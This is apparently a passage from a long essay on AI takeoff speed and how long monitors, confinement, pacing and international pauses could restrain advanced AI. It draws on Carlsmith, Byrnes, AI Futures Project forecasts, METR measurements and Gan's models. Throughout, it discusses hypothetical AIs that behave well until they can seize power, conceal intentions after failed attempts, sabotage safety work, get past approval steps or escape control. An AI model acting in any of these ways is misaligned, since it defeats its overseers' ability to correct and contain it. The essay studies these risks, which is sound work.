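Suppose that an AI has the flaw Yudkowsky described to Christiano in 2021, and behaves well only until it expects to succeed in seizing power. Its developers release a slightly stronger version every month for two years. They find and fix rude replies, invented facts and cheating on tests, but not this flaw, because it never causes a failure. The last version is strong enough to seize power, and it tries. Progress was continuous, yet the developers learned nothing about the flaw from how the earlier versions behaved. In this case Harms has the stronger argument, though he found it hard to judge whether the first dangerous AI would be like this.

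The example assumes that every version judges its chances correctly. Marks had argued that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version has a 5 percent chance of trying too early, when people can still stop it. Over 24 versions, the chance of at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. If a fast takeoff allows only two versions, the chance is about 10 percent. The calculation may overstate these chances because it treats the versions as independent, while AIs with similar training may all be equally patient.

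A failed attempt would reveal the flaw without fixing it, and training the AI not to try again may only teach it to hide its intentions better. But developers could stop releasing stronger versions while they looked for the cause. They might also find the flaw without any attempt, by studying how the AI works inside. Both kinds of investigation take time, so a slow takeoff is worth more to the gradualist than its lack of visible failures suggests.

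The two years are also useful because, as long as the AI expects to lose, it has a reason to do the work people give it.

### What the window is for

That is roughly how Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, wanted people to use the time. He argued that they should try extremely hard to get AI to help with three kinds of safety work: finding out how to build more capable AIs safely, measuring how dangerous each new AI would be, and holding back development when it would be too dangerous.

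Carlsmith called the best time to use AIs for safety work a "sweet spot", in which they are capable enough to help greatly but not yet able, given people's countermeasures, to disempower humanity. He thought people might not get such a period, and was even less sure that it would last long. His main worries included AIs that sabotage safety work while doing other work properly, and people failing to judge whether the safety work is good.

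The sweet spot is a narrower idea than the window of usefulness. It starts when AIs become useful for safety work, which may be well after they first need restraining. Better restraints make it end later, and holding back development could make it much longer.

In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considered what happens if AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while safety still depends on a small number of people. He expected them to run out of time unless very little safety work remained. AI help with safety research may not be enough either. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sweet spot would last 12 months if people did all the research. If AI makes only safety research ten times as fast, those 12 months yield ten years' worth of safety work. But if AI also makes capabilities research ten times as fast, the sweet spot shrinks to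 about five weeks and yields one year's worth, the same as with no AI help.

Anyone who hopes to use AI in this way therefore has a strong reason to restrain its use in capability research. One commenter under Harms's post described a similar plan from the safety group Redwood Research, in which developers would increase capability until AI made research 30 times as fast, then stop until they had solved alignment.

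### Byrnes's case for a sharp takeoff

All these hopes assume that the first dangerous AI will be developed from the AIs people already use. Steven Byrnes disagreed in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thought language models owe nearly all their power to imitating human text and will never become superintelligent. He expected researchers to find a different kind of learning algorithm that resembles the one in the human cortex and needs far less computing power.

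His main evidence is the brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, so researchers evidently still have an important discovery to make about learning.

Byrnes guessed that a few researchers could get from a seemingly irrelevant version of an AI to superintelligence in zero to two years, with at most about 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027* forecasts that the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's guess didn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In the terms of Bostrom's ratio, he expected low recalcitrance, so that ordinary effort would produce very rapid progress.

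Christiano had argued that a weak version of any valuable technology usually comes first and that people improve it gradually. Byrnes replied that gradual improvement requires a problem that takes a long time to fix. He couldn't think of one that would leave the AI good enough to impress people but keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He compared the new AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

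A smooth takeoff might still happen if the first brain-like AIs are very inefficient. Someone with a large data centre could then run a weak version long before anyone could run a superintelligence on cheap hardware, and might combine it with language models. Byrnes's estimate of the computing power needed comes from theories about the brain, and nobody has built the algorithm to check it.

If Byrnes is right, many restraints would fail even if the AI didn't try to outwit them. He thought a human-level AI might need only one gaming graphics card, even for training, so tens of thousands of groups could build such an AI and governments couldn't find them by watching data centres. Developers might never release an early version, so the public would have no failures to learn from and no economic boom as a warning. An AI that keeps learning might also pass a safety test and later work out how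 to do what it was tested for.

Byrnes thought Carlsmith's plan would fail whether or not the algorithm became public. If it did, takeoff would be even faster, leaving no time to use the new AI for safety. If its inventors kept it secret, outsiders couldn't assess the danger or do much of the research. One group with a long lead could choose to go slowly, but Byrnes expected this to gain months at best.

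He also doubted that a few intermediate AIs would help prevent any single AI from becoming able to take over. Even if takeoff came in three or five steps, he thought at least one step would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower all the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability grows a millionfold during takeoff. If there were three equal steps, each would multiply capability by 100. If there were five, each would multiply it by about 16. If a guard can restrain an AI eight times as capable as itself, as in the earlier example, takeoff would have to be divided into at least seven steps. If each new guard took six months to build, those steps would last three and a half years, but Byrnes allowed two years at most.

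Byrnes expected language models to remain helpful research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. The more research they can do on their own, the more they can help with safety, which would strengthen Carlsmith's plan. But they could also help someone discover the algorithm that Byrnes fears.

Byrnes had already considered that possibility and wasn't sure it mattered who found the algorithm, since he was mainly concerned with what would happen next. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was recorded in 2026, after the interviewer had been surprised by how capable and well-behaved Claude had become. Byrnes still expected a qualitatively different kind of AI. He advised working out alignment and testing procedures for it while it still seemed irrelevant, because there might not be time later.

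## Forecasts and measurements of takeoff, 2025 to 2026

Byrnes allowed at most two years for the step to superintelligence, an estimate based mainly on the brain. Other forecasters have worked from the record of AI systems already in use, and evaluators have begun to test some of their assumptions.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to do AI research. In the story, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year. OpenBrain trains each model on written rules and monitors it, but every generation is harder to supervise than the last. Agent-4, one of the later models, works against the company while appearing to comply, and prepares to shape its successor.

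The year 2027 was not the team's median estimate. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. The team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years, though the most likely year can easily have a smaller chance than all the others combined.

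In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind those dates. The new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and make all human AI researchers obsolete |
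| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best human researcher on the project by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An Automated Coder speeds up AI research by setting up experiments faster, but running them also takes computer time. A team that can code a thousand experiments a day but run only ten gains little from an even faster coder. It gains more from choosing ten better experiments. In the model, this skill is called research taste, and it includes setting directions and learning from results.

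Once AI has replaced human researchers, two trends work against each other. Ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more research, while AI's research taste keeps improving, so each experiment yields more. If taste improves quickly enough, every doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without extra computers. If it doesn't, the explosion can stall until more computers arrive. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its curve of returns, and this model comes close to doing that. But only some of its values come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

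Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent, which he raised mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo had little trust in the model's dates and less in its takeoff speeds.

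The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the project had changed its equations rather than because of new evidence about AI. Within three months, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's next revision, estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the 2027 story. At 75 percent of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

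The update also gives a simpler way to forecast that milestone, using the factor *u* by which AI speeds up programmers at a leading company. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to *u* = 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

The timeline depends heavily on the starting value of *u*. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the smallest plausible value, and from there the same growth takes 44 months. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff put *u* at 4 on average, which shortens the time to 13 months. Surveys like that are hard to rely on. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that drew on an earlier survey and objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility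 that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

The update adds a delay for retraining, which matters more for restraints than the dates do. Earlier versions let a new algorithm improve the AI at once, but in practice developers have to retrain a model before it benefits. Including this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because growth has to wait for retraining, as it did for the late neutrons in Fermi's pile. Another of the forecasters, Brendan, suspected there were more such delays that nobody had thought of, so he made a quarter of his simulated takeoffs last at least six months.

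### Eighteen months at full speed

The 18-month takeoff mentioned at the start comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. Those 18 months cover the period from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so superintelligence would come later. The project offered the number as an example and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the project's published forecasts for the same period have medians of 9 to 18 months, and even the one with the shortest median gives a one-in-ten chance that the period lasts more than 3.6 years.

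Progress is also uneven across the months. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the 18-month figure in a model where AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three. Restraints that work only up to the halfway point would look successful for more than a year, and their overseers would then have about three months to replace them.

### Forethought's software explosion

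In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden considered what would happen if AI improved only its own software, with no increase in computing power. They thought it about 60 percent likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

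A central quantity in this work is *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient does it twice as fast, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *r* = 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time than the last, and with *r* = 2, 29 percent less. With *r* = 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. Fairly small differences in *r*, which is hard to measure, therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

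Forethought measures takeoff in years of progress, while the AI Futures Project measures it in months between milestones, so their estimates can't be compared directly. Forethought's estimates are easy to apply to restraints. A restraint that would have held for three years at the ordinary pace of progress would hold for less than one in the case that Forethought considers more likely than not.

The two groups also rely on different evidence. Davidson and Houlden mainly used trends in how much computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how quickly research taste improves, and it allowed computing power to grow during the takeoff. Neither could check its answer against a past intelligence explosion. Davidson's earlier takeoff model gives some idea of how quickly the inputs become outdated. It originally predicted human-level AI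 in 2040, but with updated figures for computing power and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge such models as thoroughly as they do climate models, because the results already influence investment and policy.

### A sceptical simulation

Both groups assume that better judgement about experiments can greatly speed up research. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, calculated how large the gain could be in a simulated world.

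An agent in the simulation tests hypotheses one after another and keeps those that help. Some become available only after it has confirmed others, much as people needed electricity before they could build a radio. Intelligence is a single number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would help (a different *r* from Forethought's), then

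chance of a useful pick = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

If half the hypotheses would help, a regular agent (*β* = 0.1) has a 0.55 chance of picking a useful one and a superintelligent agent (*β* = 0.9) has a 0.95 chance, so the superintelligence finds useful hypotheses 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten would help, it is 4.8 times as fast, and if one in a hundred would, 8.3 times. Useless hypotheses, which Luuk calls noise, therefore make intelligence more valuable. But for these two agents, the advantage can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times.

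Luuk ran six scenarios a hundred times at each of five levels of intelligence. The superintelligence finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular agent. Its advantage was smallest where there was no noise and the agents already had most of the knowledge they needed. The time each test took mattered far more than intelligence. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as with physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times quicker, as with software. Luuk concluded that advocates of a fast takeoff face a dilemma, because intelligence gives a large advantage only where there is a lot to test, and testing takes time.

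But the ceiling of nine depends on the choice of *β*. If regular researchers picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling would be 900, and nobody knows the true figure. An agent's intelligence stays the same throughout a run, so the simulation contains no recursive self-improvement. Nor can a clever agent in the simulation invent a quicker test or settle several questions with one experiment. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out competition, the reuse of earlier results to build new ones, and knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

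Luuk also accepts that trial and error can be very fast when it happens entirely inside computers, as most AI research does. The paper is therefore better evidence against an AI inventing new biotechnology within a week, which Collier's biologists also doubted, than against a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software.

Luuk's most interesting result for restraints comes from two scenarios in which agents had to wait for authorisation at ten points. With fast tests, this cut the superintelligence's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas loses proportionately more by waiting. But the simulated agents can't forge a signature or persuade a guard to give one. The result therefore shows how much an approval step helps if agents can't get around it, and Yudkowsky's basement argument was that they would.

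Luuk replies that getting past a control quickly requires a flaw, access to exploit it, and enough time before anyone responds. Each of these, Luuk says, depends on how people built the particular system. Luuk agrees that if a superintelligence could always find a way through, only its goals could protect people. The paper also argues that restraints are useful at either speed, provided people set them up before a fast takeoff begins.

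### What evaluators have measured

METR's measurements of time horizons are the most widely used evidence on pace. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). That is how long the tasks take people. The model may finish them much sooner, or fail, so the figure doesn't show how long it can work unattended.

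METR had estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculated from revised data that growth had risen to tenfold a year, and predicted that it would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by 20 November 2026, when METR reported, in a review of the abilities that matter for AI research, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

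Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, so the measurement gets more expensive each time the task length doubles. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models already usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Evaluators have also tested AI agents on research as a whole, which requires taste as well as coding. One such evaluation in July 2026, in which experts reviewed the agents' work, gave early evidence that agents can handle the engineering but struggle with other essential parts of research. The evaluators saw the same failures when they repeated the evaluation with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running in different software.

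The company Prime Intellect also had several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, do AI research without internet access. It found that the models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The most successful techniques all resembled ones already in the literature.

These results fit the distinction between coding and taste. AI is advancing very quickly at work that someone can specify and check, which is the kind of work the first stage of the AI Futures Model requires. There is much less evidence that it can find new directions on its own, but a model that produces no original ideas could still let people test theirs several times as fast. The project's update also mentions some contrary evidence, preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude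 Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

Companies' reports about their own work are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one AI carrying out the later training of another from a fairly vague instruction. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in incremental work, and that full recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI that designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened. The decisions people made could include nearly all the important ones.

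### The window at METR's pace

This illustration treats a time horizon as the capability that restraints have to contain. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a restraint that holds for three doublings would be useful for 10.8 months, compared with 21 months at the older pace. A restraint twice as strong would last 3.6 months longer. If overseers doubled their own strength every 12 months, the original restraint would stay useful for 15.4 months, and if they did so every six months, for 27 months.

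At this pace, monitors could still keep up in the earlier example, where a monitor takes six months to build and can restrain an AI eight times as capable as itself. Over six months, the newest AI becomes only 3.2 times as capable as the newest monitor. But if AI research accelerated so that each doubling took half as long as the last, an eightfold increase (three doublings) would take 6.3 months, only slightly longer than it takes to build a monitor.

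A time horizon doesn't measure an AI's ability to defeat restraints. METR's tasks don't adapt to the AI's attempts, whereas people can strengthen a restraint after a failed attack. Human working time is also a poor measure of how hard a restraint is to defeat. An expert might need a month to break into a well-defended server, a minute to send an email that tricks an employee into granting access, and more than a lifetime to guess a good encryption key. A tenfold longer horizon might therefore be enough to defeat one restraint but make no difference to another.

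The 50 percent threshold is another problem, because the success rate an AI needs depends on whether its failures would be noticed. If one failure would expose it, it needs to succeed far more than half the time before trying makes sense, but a much lower rate could be enough if it can try thousands of times unnoticed. A horizon also describes only the model, while the capability level at which a restraint fails depends on the restraint too.

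Even as a measure of general capability, METR's time horizon is only one possible scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale for AI works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. The capability index from the research group Epoch AI rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Recent progress looks steady on that index but explosive on METR's scale.

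METR separately assesses the risk of AI escaping human control by studying models' abilities, their motives and the monitoring around them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small deployment of their own without people knowing. On that evidence, the period in which external restraints are useful has probably already begun, though nobody has measured how close it is to ending.

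### Slowing the developers

All of the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, though its actual pace is partly up to people. In the summer of 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

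Pacing restrains developers, whereas confinement and monitoring restrain an AI. In the window formula, stronger confinement or monitoring raises the level at which an AI escapes, while pacing lengthens the doubling time. Confinement and monitoring fail when the AI gets past them, but pacing can fail while every existing AI is still safely confined, because a company trains a new one in secret or a government reverses its policy. Since pacing acts on developers, it doesn't have to withstand a superintelligence, provided that it stops anyone from building one.

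The project's proposals from August 2026 include four ways of pacing:

- The government could pause all improvement of the most advanced models.
- Companies could have to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable.
- Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
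- Independent assessors could estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government could set a maximum.

The nine-month rule roughly matches the lesson of Bostrom's equation, that overseers gain more by limiting an AI's work on itself than by strengthening its container. The rule restrains the newest model as well as its developer, since that model has no chance to sabotage research or shape its successor. It would also have little downside if takeoff was going to be slow anyway, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to oppose it.

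Moderate limits may gain little time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from an 18-month takeoff in which companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable. Cutting that share to a quarter extends the takeoff to only 22 months. The gain is small because research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so half as much power still gives about 70 percent of the speed, and because companies keep buying chips in the meantime.

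In Gan's model, if three companies agreed on the limit that was best for them as a group, they would put only about 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, and takeoff would last 69 months. Each company would still prefer to go faster while the others kept to the limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

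### When a pause runs out of time

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries.

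In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan examined whether such a pause could last. In the paper's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that breaks the agreement later has more computing power to cheat with. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

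The leader has to discover cheating and respond before the follower can catch up. The follower would need less time to catch up as the pause goes on, so the leader needs more and more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would want to start if it cost twice as much. The agreement could last until month 25.5 if both countries also committed to equal safety research and let each other verify it, because cooperation would then be worth more to them.

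Gan's values for survival and control are invented, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The mechanism still affects any pause that stops research but not the building of data centres. A five-year pause like the one in *AI 2040* would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or limits on chips as well.

The extra time is valuable because it allows for safety research. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later monthly risk at any given level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A joint pause of 12 months lowers that to 27 percent, and one of 24 months to 7 percent, if the first country to finish its takeoff can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the chance after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower takeoff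 could expose people to dangerous AI for more months.

Slowing down while a rival keeps racing can make things worse. Gan found that an American-style limit on monthly risk, or a rule that companies use only older models for research, lowers the risk from the leader's own AI if nobody else is racing. With a rival racing, the limit raises the total risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87 percent. Both policies hold the leader back late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and so let the rival catch up. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come at that same stage, because more capable AIs could then help with safety research. Both arguments are sound on their own assumptions, and which one applies depends mainly on whether the rival slows down too.

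Some researchers think only a complete stop would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, compares several possible government strategies and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, which it calls Off Switch and Halt. The off switch would be the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. The Institute for Progress, a policy group, is more cautious about slowing down. It accepts that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but finds it less clear how much this would speed up progress, and warns that delay would also postpone the benefits of more advanced AI. It still supports some preparation now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.
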